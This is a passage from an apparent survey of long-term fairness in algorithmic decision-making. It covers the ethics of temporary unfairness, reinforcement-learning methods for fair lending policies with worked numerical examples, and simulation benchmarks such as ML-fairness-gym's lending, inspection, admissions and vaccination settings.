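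In the version with many loans per update, each person needs at least 5(*c*₊ − *c*₋) log *T* loans before every update, where *c*₊ and *c*₋ are the score changes after repayment and default and *T* is the number of rounds. Jabbari and Wang used changes of +2 and −10 in one of their simulations. With those changes and 100 rounds, each person would need about 276 loans before every update.

Both results also require a fairness rule loose enough to allow for people who never qualify for a loan. If one group has more of these people, the investment policy does not close the part of the gap that results from this difference.

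A simulation with a million people suggests that the idea may work under weaker assumptions. Over 100 rounds, the investment policy narrowed the gap and earned more in total than a policy that maximised immediate profit or either of two policies that limited the gap in every round. However, Jabbari and Wang drew the population from their baseline settings, in which a default costs the bank only as much as a repayment earns, so investing in weaker borrowers is cheap. At the earlier ratio of four to one, it would cost much more, and the bank would have to wait longer to get its money back.

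### Can a fairer future justify unfairness now?

Jabbari and Wang describe the early loss as a "down payment" on a more equal future. In their model the bank bears this loss, and few people would object to that on moral grounds. But sometimes the loss falls on the people whom the system treats unfairly. In the first vaccine schedule, country B waits two months so that delivery can be economical. If a hiring system is unfair while it learns, early applicants are treated unfairly and later ones benefit from the accuracy that results. The price of fairness measures only the decision-maker's losses, so it omits both of these harms.

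Temporary unfairness can be worth accepting. Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks, in *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice*, compare it to a clinical trial, in which some patients may miss out on the better treatment so that doctors can learn which one is better. They also discuss Hu and Chen's model of the labour market, in which employers take group membership into account for a limited time. This can move the market to a state where the groups remain equal even after employers stop. Someone who considers any use of group membership unfair would have to weigh its temporary use against inequality that might otherwise last indefinitely.

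Fazelpour and colleagues nonetheless argue that we should judge the trajectory morally, not only where it ends, and that injustices along the way do not become acceptable just because they are temporary. They also point out that societies rarely reach a final state. A bank that lends year after year, for example, has no obvious final year, so there may be no date on which anyone can check whether it kept a promise to be fair in the end.

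How quickly a policy reduces unfairness also matters. Suppose one policy cuts the gap in approval rates from 20 percentage points to 5 within two years but no further, while another reduces it steadily to 1 point over ten years. An auditor in year 10 would prefer the slower policy. But the gap is smaller under the faster policy until almost year 8, which matters to everyone who applies before then. Fazelpour and colleagues offer no general formula for choosing between such policies, because the choice depends on how to weigh harm to people now against harm to people later, and on what each generation is entitled to.

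Fazelpour and colleagues think it isn't enough to score every moment and add up the results, as anytime fairness can do. In their view, a bad year in which a lender learns how to treat people better is worth more than an equally bad year in which it learns nothing, and a plan the lender can revise is better than one it can't, even when the sum of yearly gaps is the same.

Because long-term effects are hard to predict, the philosopher Jon Elster proposes judging the procedure instead of the outcomes. An institution should remove known biases from the way it makes decisions and then accept the results. Fazelpour and colleagues reply that Elster himself allows for overruling bad results, which requires looking at outcomes. Calling something a bias also assumes some idea of what a good decision would be.

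They respond to uncertainty by preferring *robust* policies, which give reasonably good results under a wide range of conditions, over policies that give ideal results only if everything goes as predicted. For example, Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton simulated a job market in which only some employers aimed for demographic parity. The benefit to the disadvantaged group could fall much faster than the share of employers taking part, so a policy that looked effective with full participation could achieve little if only some employers took part.

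Justifying present unfairness by its future benefits has a serious weakness, because the unfairness is certain but the benefits depend on a prediction about how people will respond. In the lending models described earlier, those responses were assumptions. A bank that asks one group to wait should at least have evidence of how people will respond, and should change course if the gap between groups does not narrow when it predicted.

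Requiring fairness at every moment has these problems too, because the definition of fairness may take an unjust future for granted. Fazelpour and colleagues imagine a customer-facing job in a highly racist society. The better-qualified of two candidates belongs to a minority, and customers' prejudice would make that person less successful in the job and more likely to leave. An employer that chooses the other candidate for this reason goes along with the racism. Yet if the prejudice makes the better-qualified candidate worth less to the employer in the long run, Jabbari and colleagues' rule allows the employer to prefer the other candidate every time.

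## How are policies trained to be fair over time?

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest return, regardless of how the benefits are distributed. A designer who also wants fairness has to change the objective, the learning signal, or the data. Most of the methods below learn by trial and error how people respond to decisions. Valdrighi and colleagues note that earlier methods rely either on known dynamics or on the freedom to explore at random while learning. Few real lenders have either, so researchers have mostly used simulated people. In the examples below, B is the disadvantaged group.

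### Setting a limit on disparity

A bank can train its lending policy to earn as much as possible within a fairness constraint. In *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2021) adapted one-shot fairness criteria to MDPs and developed algorithms for learning policies that satisfy them. Their simulation of loan applicants showed why such algorithms need to account for the effects of decisions. In *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, Yin, Raab and colleagues (2023) pointed out that this approach explores first, then commits to a policy, and requires a finite set of states and actions. They wanted a method that keeps learning and can choose from a continuous range of cutoffs.

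In their set-up, the state is the whole population, including everyone's group, features and qualifications. The action is a decision rule, such as one cutoff for each group. Each step produces a reward *r* and a fairness score *g*, which is 1 minus the disparity, and both lie between 0 and 1. Over *H* steps, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} g_t\Big] \ge c$$

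The algorithm deals with the constraint by putting a price on disparity. It aims for a high total of *r* + ν*g*, where the price ν is called a *multiplier*, and it adjusts the price after every run of *H* steps, or *episode*:

$$\nu \leftarrow \nu + \eta\,(c - \hat{G})$$

Here Ĝ is the estimated fairness total of the current policy, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The multiplier stays between zero and a fixed cap.

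Suppose a bank plans for ten years and allows a total disparity of 0.5, so *c* = 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. Its current policy has a gap in approval rates of 12 percentage points every year, so Ĝ = 10 − 1.2 = 8.8. With η = 0.5 and a multiplier of 1, the new multiplier is 1 + 0.5 × (9.5 − 8.8) = 1.35. The current policy earns a total reward of 7.0, while a fairer one earns 6.2 and has a fairness total of 9.5. With the old multiplier, the current policy scores higher, at 15.8 to 15.7. With the new one, the fairer policy scores higher, at 19.0 to 18.9. If the bank later cuts its total disparity to 0.3, the multiplier falls to 1.25.

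Yin and colleagues' algorithm, L-UCBFair, estimates the reward and fairness totals separately and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. They proved that, with high probability, both the reward it loses and the amount by which it breaks the fairness limit grow roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. Running four times as many episodes therefore doubles the bound on the total violation and halves the bound on the average per episode. This guarantee is more useful for a system that runs thousands of episodes than for a bank whose episodes last ten years, because the bank would need 1,000 years to complete 100 episodes.

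The proof also assumes that rewards, fairness scores and transition probabilities are linear in a known set of features, and that at least one policy satisfies the fairness limit by a margin. In the experiments, Yin and colleagues used a neural network to estimate suitable features in advance, so the algorithm had some information about the dynamics before it started.

In one simulation, high approval rates made people less qualified over time. The reward counted approvals of qualified people and did not penalise approvals of unqualified people, so a short-sighted policy approved many people at first, and qualification rates then fell. L-UCBFair earned less reward early on, but it raised qualification rates and did better in the long run. In another simulation, based on census data, the short-sighted policies drove the groups' qualification rates apart. One of these policies violated demographic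 parity more and more over time, even though it was penalised for doing so.

Yin and colleagues also tried R-TD3, a standard deep learning algorithm with a fairness weight that rises over the episode. In a ten-year episode, for example, fairness would make up 10 percent of the objective in the first year and all of it in the last. R-TD3 has no guarantee, but it also learned to equalise qualification rates, with a lower average loss than L-UCBFair. Because the weight starts low, people who apply early get the least protection, which is the trade-off discussed in the previous section.

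A limit on the ten-year total also lets a bank concentrate its unfairness in a few years. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (2022) describes training with a penalty at every step, based on the square of the gap between the groups' rates. A single year with a 20-point gap is then penalized ten times as much as ten years with 2-point gaps. In an experiment with Black and non-Hispanic white individuals, this method had smaller fairness violations than the alternatives at the same level of reward.

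*What Hides behind Unfairness?* (2024) presents InsightFair, a planner that learns several models of the environment and simulates the next few steps under each candidate plan. It ranks the plans by return, adjusted for the predicted gap in well-being between groups. It also estimates how much the environment's response differs between two people from different groups when their state and the action are the same. For example, if people in group B gain fewer points than people in group A for repaying the same loan, the bank's decisions don't cause that difference, and a fairer lending rule can only compensate for it.

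### Changing the learning signal

*Policy-gradient* methods adjust a policy directly, by making actions more likely if they turn out better than the policy's average. The difference from that average is the *advantage*:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where V(*s*) is the expected return from state *s* under the current policy. Suppose approving a certain kind of applicant is worth 103 to the bank, denying is worth 99, and the bank currently approves half of them. The average is 101, so approval has an advantage of +2 and training makes it more likely. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which most of the studies below use, also limits how far the policy can move in one update.

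A-PPO (Yu et al., 2022) adds a fairness term to the advantage and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged. For example, if approving an applicant would widen the gap in true positive rates, a penalty of 3 would turn an advantage of +2 into −1, and training would make approval less likely.

Hu, Lear and Zhang, in *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning*, object that this only applies one-shot criteria over a longer period. They wanted training to narrow the underlying gap between the groups as well. They measure that gap by the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the average amount by which credit scores would have to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. If Δₜ is the distance at step *t*, their method, F-PPO, adds λR to the advantage, where

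$$R = \begin{cases} \min(0,\ \Delta_t - \Delta_{t+1}) & \text{if recent decisions were unfair} \\ \max(0,\ \Delta_t - \Delta_{t+1}) & \text{if recent decisions were fair} \end{cases}$$

In the lending experiment, recent decisions count as fair if true positive rates over the last 300 steps differ by at most 5 percentage points between groups. If recent decisions were fair and the distance falls from 3.0 to 2.9, the current decision gets a bonus of 0.1 (with λ = 1). If they were unfair and the distance rises from 3.0 to 3.1, it gets a penalty of 0.1. When the two kinds of fairness conflict, the advantage doesn't change, so a bank that treats current applicants fairly gets no penalty for increasing the distance.

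Hu and colleagues proved that a small distance limits the violation of demographic parity if the probability of approval changes smoothly with the score. Many lenders instead use a cutoff, which the proof doesn't cover. If everyone in A scores 601 and everyone in B scores 599, the distance is only 2 points, but a cutoff of 600 approves all of A and none of B.

Because laws may require fairness at every step, F-PPO also corrects individual decisions, both during training and afterwards. The algorithm switches a decision the policy proposes if the opposite one would make recent decisions fairer and the policy's approval probability is close enough to 50 percent. A threshold sets how close it must be. For example, a threshold of 0.2 allows switches when the probability is between 40 and 60 percent. In the lending experiment, the threshold started at zero and rose during training. By Hu and colleagues'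 formula, it would reach about 0.99 after 350 rounds, when almost any decision could be switched. The method also requires knowing which applicants would have repaid, including those the bank denied.

F-PPO, plain PPO, A-PPO and a bank that satisfies equal opportunity at every step all earned similar rewards in the lending simulation, and all except plain PPO kept the gap in true positive rates below 0.1. But the distance between the groups' credit scores kept shrinking only under F-PPO. It grew under A-PPO and ended up larger than under any other method.

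In the earlier worked example based on Liu and colleagues' model, equal opportunity held, but the gap in credit scores widened because the advantaged group had more people who were likely to repay. A bank that wants the scores to converge has to include convergence in the objective.

A-PPO's poor result may partly reflect how it was set up. In *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics*, Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues (2024) tuned every method they compared, and A-PPO ended their lending simulation with a credit gap of 2.31, compared with 3.02 for plain PPO. So a one-shot criterion can narrow the gap in some cases, but it isn't a reliable substitute for measuring the gap itself.

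### Maximising a welfare function

A designer can maximise a welfare function of the groups' returns instead of limiting disparity. Siddique and colleagues do this in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, using the generalised Gini function described earlier. Their algorithm estimates each group's return separately and gives more weight to improvements for worse-off groups.

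Suppose A's expected return is 10 and B's is 2, and the welfare function gives the lower return a weight of 0.8 and the higher one 0.2. An action has an advantage of +3 for A and −1 for B. Training on the total return would make this action more likely, because its advantages sum to +2. With the welfare weights, its weighted advantage is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so training makes it less likely. If B's return later overtakes A's, the weights swap.

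This approach breaks a shortcut that many reinforcement learning algorithms use. The *Bellman equation* defines the value of the best action in terms of the best action at the next step:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\right]$$

An algorithm can find the best action in each state without considering what it would do in unrelated states because returns add up. Welfare doesn't add up in this way, since applying a welfare function to a sum of rewards is not the same as applying it to each reward and summing the results.

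Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong. In a weak economy the bank has no choice, and A and B get returns of (10, 0). In a strong one it can choose between (0, 10) and (4, 4). If the aim is to raise the lower of the two expected returns, the bank should choose (0, 10), which gives expected returns of (5, 5), while (4, 4) gives (7, 2). This is true even though (4, 4) has the higher minimum in a strong economy alone. The better choice in a strong economy depends on what happens in a weak one, so the algorithm has to improve the policy as a whole.

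The best policy may also be random. Suppose a bank can make one loan a year, worth 3 to a borrower in group A or 1 to a borrower in group B. If the bank has no memory and γ = 0.9, always lending to A gives the two groups returns of (30, 0), and always lending to B gives (0, 10). Lending to A with probability 1/4 each year gives both groups an expected return of 7.5. With the weights above, always lending to A scores 6, always lending to B scores 2, and the random policy scores 7.5. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, but here both fixed choices score lower than the random policy. A bank with a memory could instead lend to the groups in turn, which might be easier to defend to two applicants with identical files.

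Siddique and colleagues adapted several standard algorithms and tested them on species conservation, traffic lights and data-centre traffic. The adapted versions distributed returns more evenly than the originals. None of these tests involved discrimination between groups of people. To use the method in lending, a bank would have to define what each group gets out of a loan, and someone would have to choose the weights. Kim and colleagues' FairDICE has a similar aim but uses only recorded data.

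### Changing the rewards and observations

Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues leave the learning algorithm alone and change the problem it has to solve. A regulator could take this approach with a bank that has no interest in fairness, by changing what the bank earns from each loan. The method relies on *bisimulation*, a way of testing whether two situations are interchangeable. Two states are bisimilar if they give the same rewards and lead to equivalent states with the same probabilities. A *bisimulation metric* measures how far two states are from this ideal under a policy π:

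$$d(i,j) = |R^\pi(i) - R^\pi(j)| + \gamma\, W_d(i,j)$$

The first term is the difference in expected reward. The second is the Wasserstein distance between the states that follow *i* and *j*, computed using *d* itself. If the bank earns 4 more from someone in A than from someone in B this year and the two are interchangeable afterwards, their distance is 4. If the difference recurs every year and γ = 0.9, the distance is 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40.

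The difference in expected return between two states never exceeds this distance, so if the distance between people in different groups shrinks to zero, the expected returns from them must be equal. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues call this demographic parity, but it is closer to the return parity described earlier. In lending, these returns go to the bank.

Their algorithm, the Bisimulator, repeats four steps:

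1. It runs the current policy and records what happens.
2. It fits a correction to the rewards that makes them more similar across groups. Because the groups' scores may barely overlap, it compares people at similar positions within their own groups, such as the top quarter of A with the top quarter of B.
3. It adjusts how scores change in the data that the policy sees, so that the groups' next states also become more similar.
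4. It trains the policy on the altered problem with an ordinary algorithm such as PPO.

In the lending simulation, the third step raised the scores of people in group B more for repaying and lowered them less for defaulting. This changed only the scores the bank saw, and people's actual chances of repaying stayed the same. The gap between groups was much smaller in the adjusted scores than in the real ones, so an auditor has to check the real ones.

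| Method | Average return | Final credit gap | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 3,869 | 3.02 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Equal opportunity at every step | 3,794 | 2.71 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 3,440 | 2.52 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| A-PPO | 3,366 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| ELBERT-PO | 3,636 | 2.28 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Bisimulator with PPO | 3,583 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

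ELBERT-PO, Xu and colleagues' training method, changes the advantage to equalise long-term benefit rates. Its results are within the margin of error of the Bisimulator's, and both are clearly fairer than plain PPO but earn 6 or 7 percent less return. PPO with a multiplier was erratic, with a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 0.18 on its true positive rate for B. This supports Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues' view that constrained training is hard to get right.

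A bank can achieve true positive rates of 1.00 by approving everyone. The rates don't count loans to people who default, so interpreting them also requires the number of loans. The adjusted scores made little difference, since a version of the Bisimulator that changed only the rewards had the same true positive rates and a credit gap of 2.22.

In a second version of the simulation, repayment also depended on a hidden trait, conscientiousness. The Bisimulator earned slightly more than plain PPO in this version (2,116 against 2,013) and had a much smaller credit gap (1.55 against 2.54). Fairness did not reduce the bank's earnings here, perhaps because credit scores predicted repayment less accurately.

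Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues did not prove that the Bisimulator converges to a fair policy. The distance depends on the policy and the policy depends on the altered rewards, so each keeps changing as the other does. They describe convergence for methods of this kind as an open problem.

### Treating people as if their group were different

A policy is *counterfactually fair* if each person would have had the same chance of each decision had their sensitive attribute been different. In *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) process the data before training so that the policy would receive the same input for a person whatever their sensitive attribute.

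One motivating case is a programme for reducing opioid misuse. Each week, a system decides whether a patient gets a short automated call, a longer automated call or a call from a counsellor. Earlier research suggests that Hispanic patients often report fewer pain conditions, possibly for cultural reasons. A system that relies on reported pain could therefore give them fewer counsellor calls, even if it has no data on their ethnicity.

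The method assumes that each observed feature depends on the person's group, their previous state, the previous action and one hidden personal factor. The feature must always increase with the hidden factor. Under this assumption, a person would keep the same rank if they belonged to the other group.

Suppose an applicant from group B has a credit score of 650, which is higher than 70 percent of B's scores. In group A, the score at that rank is 710. The algorithm replaces the applicant's score with the pair (710, 650). An applicant from A with a score of 710 gets the same pair, so any policy that uses only these pairs must treat the two applicants alike. The next year, the algorithm ranks the B applicant's new score among those of people in B who had a score of 650 and received the same decision. It then finds the score at the same rank among people in A who had a score of 710 and received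 that decision. It also replaces each reward with an average of the estimated rewards in the two groups, weighted by group size. An ordinary algorithm can then learn from the processed records.

With a single continuous feature, a policy that treats people with the same rank within their groups alike also approves both groups at the same rate in the first round, because each range of ranks contains the same share of each group. The method can therefore cause the same harm that Liu and colleagues found with demographic parity. Counterfactual fairness also doesn't require the groups' circumstances to become more equal.

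Zhang, Zeng and colleagues proved limits on unfairness and lost return. These limits generally tighten with more data, as long as the estimates of people's counterfactual states improve. An earlier method of this kind needed the stricter assumption that the hidden factor is simply added to the feature. In a simulation that broke this assumption, the new method was fairer than every alternative except choosing at random, but it earned a lower return than a policy that ignored fairness.

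They also applied it to records of 207 patients who spent 12 weeks in the opioid programme. They measured unfairness as the share of decisions that would change if the patient's attribute were different.

| Sensitive attribute | Policy that uses the attribute | Policy that leaves it out | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 45% | 17% | 11% |
| Ethnicity | 46% | 17% | 10% |
| Sex | 66% | 6% | 9% |
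| Age | 35% | 13% | 10% |

Leaving out the attribute removed much of the unfairness. For sex, it worked better than the new method, perhaps because errors in estimating the counterfactuals outweighed the small bias that remained. Nobody can observe what a patient would have reported as a member of another group, so Zhang, Zeng and colleagues calculated these percentages from their own method's estimates. The improvement in the table is real only if those estimates are good. The data also provide little evidence about how much fairness lowers a policy's value, because the estimated values of all the policies, including one that chose at random, lay between 56.9 and 57.5, with standard deviations of about 0.5 to 0.8.

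### Designing a fair equilibrium

A bank that changes its policy every year while it learns may treat the same applicant differently each year. Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, instead look for one fixed policy that eventually leads the population to a fair state.

Suppose credit is either good or poor. Under one policy, 20 percent of the people in B with poor credit improve it each year, and 10 percent of those with good credit lose it. B's share with good credit settles at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1) = 67 percent, wherever it starts. If the rates in A are 30 and 15 percent, A settles at 67 percent too. From a starting point of 30 percent, B reaches about 60 percent after five years.

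With more credit levels, the population also approaches a single long-run distribution, provided that people can eventually get from any level to any other and the process is not locked into a regular cycle. This follows from a standard theorem about Markov chains. Rateike and colleagues estimate how people move between levels and calculate the long-run distribution for each candidate policy. They then choose the most profitable policy that meets both conditions and is fair in the long run, for example by having nearly equal true positive rates.

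If no such policy exists, no other training method can produce a fixed policy that keeps the population in the desired state under the same dynamics. The designer then has to choose a different target or change something other than the lending decisions.

Rateike and colleagues tested the approach on the credit data that Liu and colleagues used, with scores grouped into four levels. Their policy reached the same fair state from every starting distribution they tried, and earned only slightly less than a policy that maximised short-term profit. A policy retrained at every step for equal opportunity became fair by lending to everyone. In this simulation, however, a default left the borrower's score unchanged, so risky loans could not do the harm they did in Liu and colleagues' model.

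The method works less well when the designer has to estimate the dynamics. Rateike and colleagues tested this with simulated histories based on COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending. The target was a gap in true positive rates of at most 0.01.

| How the designer learns the dynamics | Long-run utility | Long-run gap | Total gap over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows them already | 0.049 | 0.009 | 3.3 |
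| From past records | 0.049 | 0.070 | 13.0 |
| By trial and error from scratch | 0.043 | 0.080 | 15.4 |
| From past records, then ten updates | 0.049 | 0.010 | 5.1 |

With past records alone, the policy missed the fairness target by a factor of seven. Its utility was almost as high as with full knowledge, so a designer who checked only utility would not have noticed the unfairness. Ten rounds of new data brought the policy close to the fairness target, but datasets on reoffending typically record outcomes after two years, so ten rounds could take 20 years.

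The approach also separates temporary help from lasting change. If a government pays off some debts in B, more people there have good credit the next year, but in the example above the share still settles at 67 percent. If advice to rejected applicants raises the yearly rate of improvement from 20 to 30 percent, the share settles at 75 percent. In one simulation by Rateike and colleagues, advice of this kind raised approvals among likely repayers from about 81 to 94 percent. One-off changes to people's scores brought some populations to the fair state sooner, but made another less fair for a while and delayed its progress to that state.

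In an earlier version of the paper (2023), Rateike and colleagues also considered a non-profit lender that wants to raise qualification rates without losing money in the long run. For about the first 40 steps, its policy was fairer than one that maximised profit under equal opportunity, but it then became highly unfair. Its designers had set no long-run limit on unfairness, and a 40-step test would not have revealed the problem.

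### What the methods assume

All of these methods need data on which group each person belongs to. Gohar and colleagues point out that privacy laws restrict access to this data, and that long-term fairness without it is largely unexplored. They also warn that reinforcement learning often needs too much data to be suitable for real settings. Training on past records or estimating the dynamics first reduces the need for live experiments, but fairness then depends on the quality of the records and estimates.

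| Approach | What it needs | What researchers have proved | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint with a multiplier (L-UCBFair) | Repeated trials, linear dynamics and a policy that meets the limit with room to spare | The average violation shrinks as episodes accumulate | Treats people unfairly while learning, and may need far too many episodes |
| Changed advantage (A-PPO, F-PPO) | Repeated trials and a measure of disparity at each step | For F-PPO, similar score distributions limit disparity under smooth decision rules, but training may not produce them | Equal rates can coexist with a growing credit gap |
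| Welfare function | A separate return for each group, and weights | The function rewards more equal returns, but deep learning may not find the best policy | May require random decisions, and depends on how returns are measured |
| Bisimulation | Repeated trials and control over the bank's rewards | Returns are equal if the distance reaches zero, but training may not get there | Equal returns for the bank may not benefit borrowers |
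| Counterfactual preprocessing | Past records, and hidden factors that preserve people's ranks | Limits on unfairness that tighten as the estimates improve | Nobody can check the counterfactuals directly |
| Equilibrium design | Accurate, unchanging dynamics and a fair state that a fixed policy can reach | The population approaches the fair state from any starting point | Errors in the dynamics can leave it unfair, and the approach may be unfair on the way |

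## Which simulated settings are used, and what do they leave out?

Most of the evidence about long-term fairness in the previous sections comes from simulations. Researchers use them because a fixed dataset can't show how people would have responded to a policy that nobody tried. Fixed datasets are still common in algorithmic fairness research as a whole. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) surveyed 558 articles from 2014 to mid-2021 and found that 118 used Adult, a dataset based on a US survey from March 1994, and 81 used COMPAS, the reoffending data mentioned earlier.

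Suppose a bank tests a more generous lending rule on its past records. Srinivasan points out that the records don't show whether the people the bank denied would have repaid, or how the new rule would have changed later credit scores. The extra borrowers would have gained points by repaying or lost them by defaulting.

In a simulation, the researcher writes the rules for how people respond. According to ML-fairness-gym's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, a user can therefore check whether a denied applicant would have repaid, or what would have happened at any step if the bank had acted differently. But the accuracy of these answers depends on how closely the rules match real people's behavior.

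### Lending, inspections and admissions

ML-fairness-gym follows the design of OpenAI's Gym, a widely used toolkit for reinforcement learning. A decision-maker, such as a bank, observes the situation and acts, and the simulated population changes in response. The user chooses what the decision-maker should maximise and which fairness measures to calculate, so the rewards and measures in this table are only typical choices.

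| Setting | State | Action | Reward | How people respond | Fairness measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Each group's credit scores and the current applicant | Approve or deny | Profit | Scores rise after repayment and fall after default | Gaps in true positive rates, scores or loans |
| Attention allocation | Incident rates at several sites | Divide inspectors among the sites | Incidents found | Incidents may fall where inspectors go and rise elsewhere | Chance of discovery at each site |
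| College admissions | Applicants' scores and their costs of raising them | Set a cutoff | Correct decisions | Applicants pay to raise their scores if admission is worth it | Cost to qualified applicants in each group |
| Disease control | Everyone's health and contacts | Choose whom to vaccinate | Fewer sick days | The disease spreads between contacts | Sick days per person or community |

The lending setting extends Liu and colleagues' one-step model to many steps. A two-step example shows how it works. Groups A and B have 100 people each, and B is disadvantaged. Everyone in A has a credit score of 700. In B, 40 people have a score of 700 and 60 have a score of 600. People with scores of 700 or more repay 90 percent of the time, those with 600 to 699 repay 60 percent of the time, and those below 600 never repay. Repaying adds 50 points to a person's score, and defaulting subtracts 100.

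One bank maximises profit by lending only to people with scores of 700 or more. Another keeps true positive rates at 100 percent in both groups by lending to everyone with a score of at least 600. In year 1, both banks lend to the 40 highest-scoring applicants in group B, of whom 36 repay. The second bank also lends to the other 60, of whom 36 repay and 24 default. In year 2, each bank applies its same rule to the new scores. The 24 defaulters among those 60 now have scores of 500, so they can no longer get a loan.

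| | Start | Profit, year 1 | Profit, year 2 | Equal opportunity, year 1 | Equal opportunity, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, A | 700 | 735 | 767 | 735 | 766 |
| Mean score, B | 640 | 654 | 667 | 648 | 657 |
| Gap | 60 | 81 | 100 | 87 | 109 |
| Loans to B so far | 0 | 40 | 76 | 100 | 176 |

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in their longer simulations, which Srinivasan summarises. The bank that had to satisfy equal opportunity sometimes used a lower cutoff for the disadvantaged group. This widened the credit gap compared with profit maximisation, but also gave the group significantly more loans. Srinivasan concludes that the policy could be judged better or worse for the group, depending on whether one looks at loans or credit scores. However, the number of loans may overstate the benefit to the group. In the example above, about 48 of the 176 loans end in default,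 compared with about 8 of the 76 under profit maximisation.

In the attention-allocation setting, an agency has too few inspectors to cover every site. The setting draws on a study of police patrols, *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues, 2018). That paper defines fairness as an equal chance of arrest for people who commit a crime, whichever district they live in.

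Suppose district 1 has 10 incidents a year and district 2 has 8, and an inspector finds half of the incidents in the district they visit. An inspector who always goes where there are more incidents will visit district 1 every year and never find anything in district 2. But if incidents fall by two a year where the inspector goes and rise by two elsewhere, district 2 has 10 incidents in year 2 and district 1 has 8, so the inspector switches. After two years, the inspector has found 5 of 18 incidents in each district. The same rule is therefore fair only in the second case. The rule also requires knowing the true number of incidents. An agency that relies on its own past discoveries can keep returning to the same district, which is the predictive-policing problem discussed in the next section.

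The admissions setting draws partly on *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018). Applicants can pay to raise their scores, for instance by taking a test-preparation course, without becoming more qualified. Suppose applicants are qualified if their true score is at least 70, and admission is worth 10 to each of them. Raising a score by a point costs 1 in group A and 2 in group B. With a cutoff of 70, people in A can get in with a true score of 60 and people in B with 65. If the college raises the cutoff to 80, it admits exactly the qualified applicants in A, but qualified applicants in B with true scores below 75 find it too expensive to reach 80.

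Qualified applicants in A are also worse off, because someone with a true score of 72 now has to pay 8 to get in. Milli and colleagues use the term *social burden* for the cost qualified people must pay to be accepted. They proved that it rises whenever the institution gains by guarding against this behaviour, and showed that it can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups. ML-fairness-gym simulates this over repeated rounds, so a college can learn from earlier ones. D'Amour and colleagues concluded from their simulations of lending, inspections and admissions that analysing a single step gives an incomplete picture of a policy's long-term consequences.

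### Vaccines in a social network

A companion paper by Atwood, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019), *Fair treatment allocations in social networks*, added the disease-control setting. Each person is susceptible, infected or recovered. A susceptible person with *m* infected contacts becomes infected at the next step with probability

$$p = 1 - (1-\tau)^m$$

where τ is the chance that a single contact passes on the disease. With τ = 0.25, the probability is 25 percent with one infected contact and 58 percent with three. Infected people recover with a fixed probability at each step and are then immune. A vaccine makes a susceptible person immune but doesn't help anyone who is already infected. The planner knows everyone's health and contacts, which Atwood and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic for public health today.

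One setting has 11 people in a line, each in contact only with their neighbours, and a planner with a single vaccine. Without the vaccine, people in the middle can expect the most sick days and people at the ends the fewest. If the planner has to use the vaccine before anyone falls ill, no strategy, even a random one, gives everyone the same expected number of sick days. This differs from one-shot classification, where randomising can always achieve equal opportunity.

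If the planner can wait to see who falls ill first, a strategy that equalises expected sick days does exist. It leaves everyone at least as well off as vaccinating someone at random would. But it leads to more sick days on average than the most efficient strategy, which is to vaccinate the first patient's neighbour on the side with more people.

Atwood and colleagues also used a real network, the recorded friendships among 34 members of a karate club, with one vaccine available per step. Without vaccines, the club could expect 58 sick days in total. Prioritizing the best-connected members for vaccination cut this to between 25.2 and 25.6, depending on how connectedness was measured, and lowered everyone's risk. Members with a middling number of connections then had the highest risk, because they had enough contacts to catch the disease but too few to get an early vaccine. The same pattern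 appeared in an artificial network of 100 people. A planner who compared only the best- and worst-connected people would miss this group.

A deep reinforcement learning algorithm did worse than these simple rules and strongly favoured one of the club's two factions. Atwood and colleagues hesitate to draw conclusions from this unfairness because the algorithm performed so poorly overall.

### From teaching examples to benchmark

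ML-fairness-gym has no leaderboards because different notions of fairness are often difficult to compare. Its FAQ recommends that researchers publish their settings, random seeds and a program that reproduces their results. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues nonetheless call the lending and admissions settings a standard benchmark and cite four other papers that used it.

Researchers have also reimplemented the settings for Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI's Gym, made credit scores drift over time, and taken starting scores from real credit data. Even a small change can matter. In Liu and colleagues' model, people who are denied loans keep their scores. If scores instead drifted down by five points a year regardless of the bank's decisions, a group that got no loans would lose 50 points in ten years. Two methods tested on "lending" may therefore have faced different problems, so their published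 results may not be comparable.

Some simulations, often called *semi-synthetic*, combine real data, such as people's credit scores, with invented responses to decisions. For example, Liu and colleagues' experiment used the 2003 credit data but assumed how many points borrowers gain or lose. If repayment had added 50 points instead of 75, a loan to someone with a 70 percent chance of repaying would have lowered their score by 10 points on average instead of raising it. Real data make the starting gap between groups more believable, but they aren't evidence of whether lending will widen it.

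### Hiring and fraud detection

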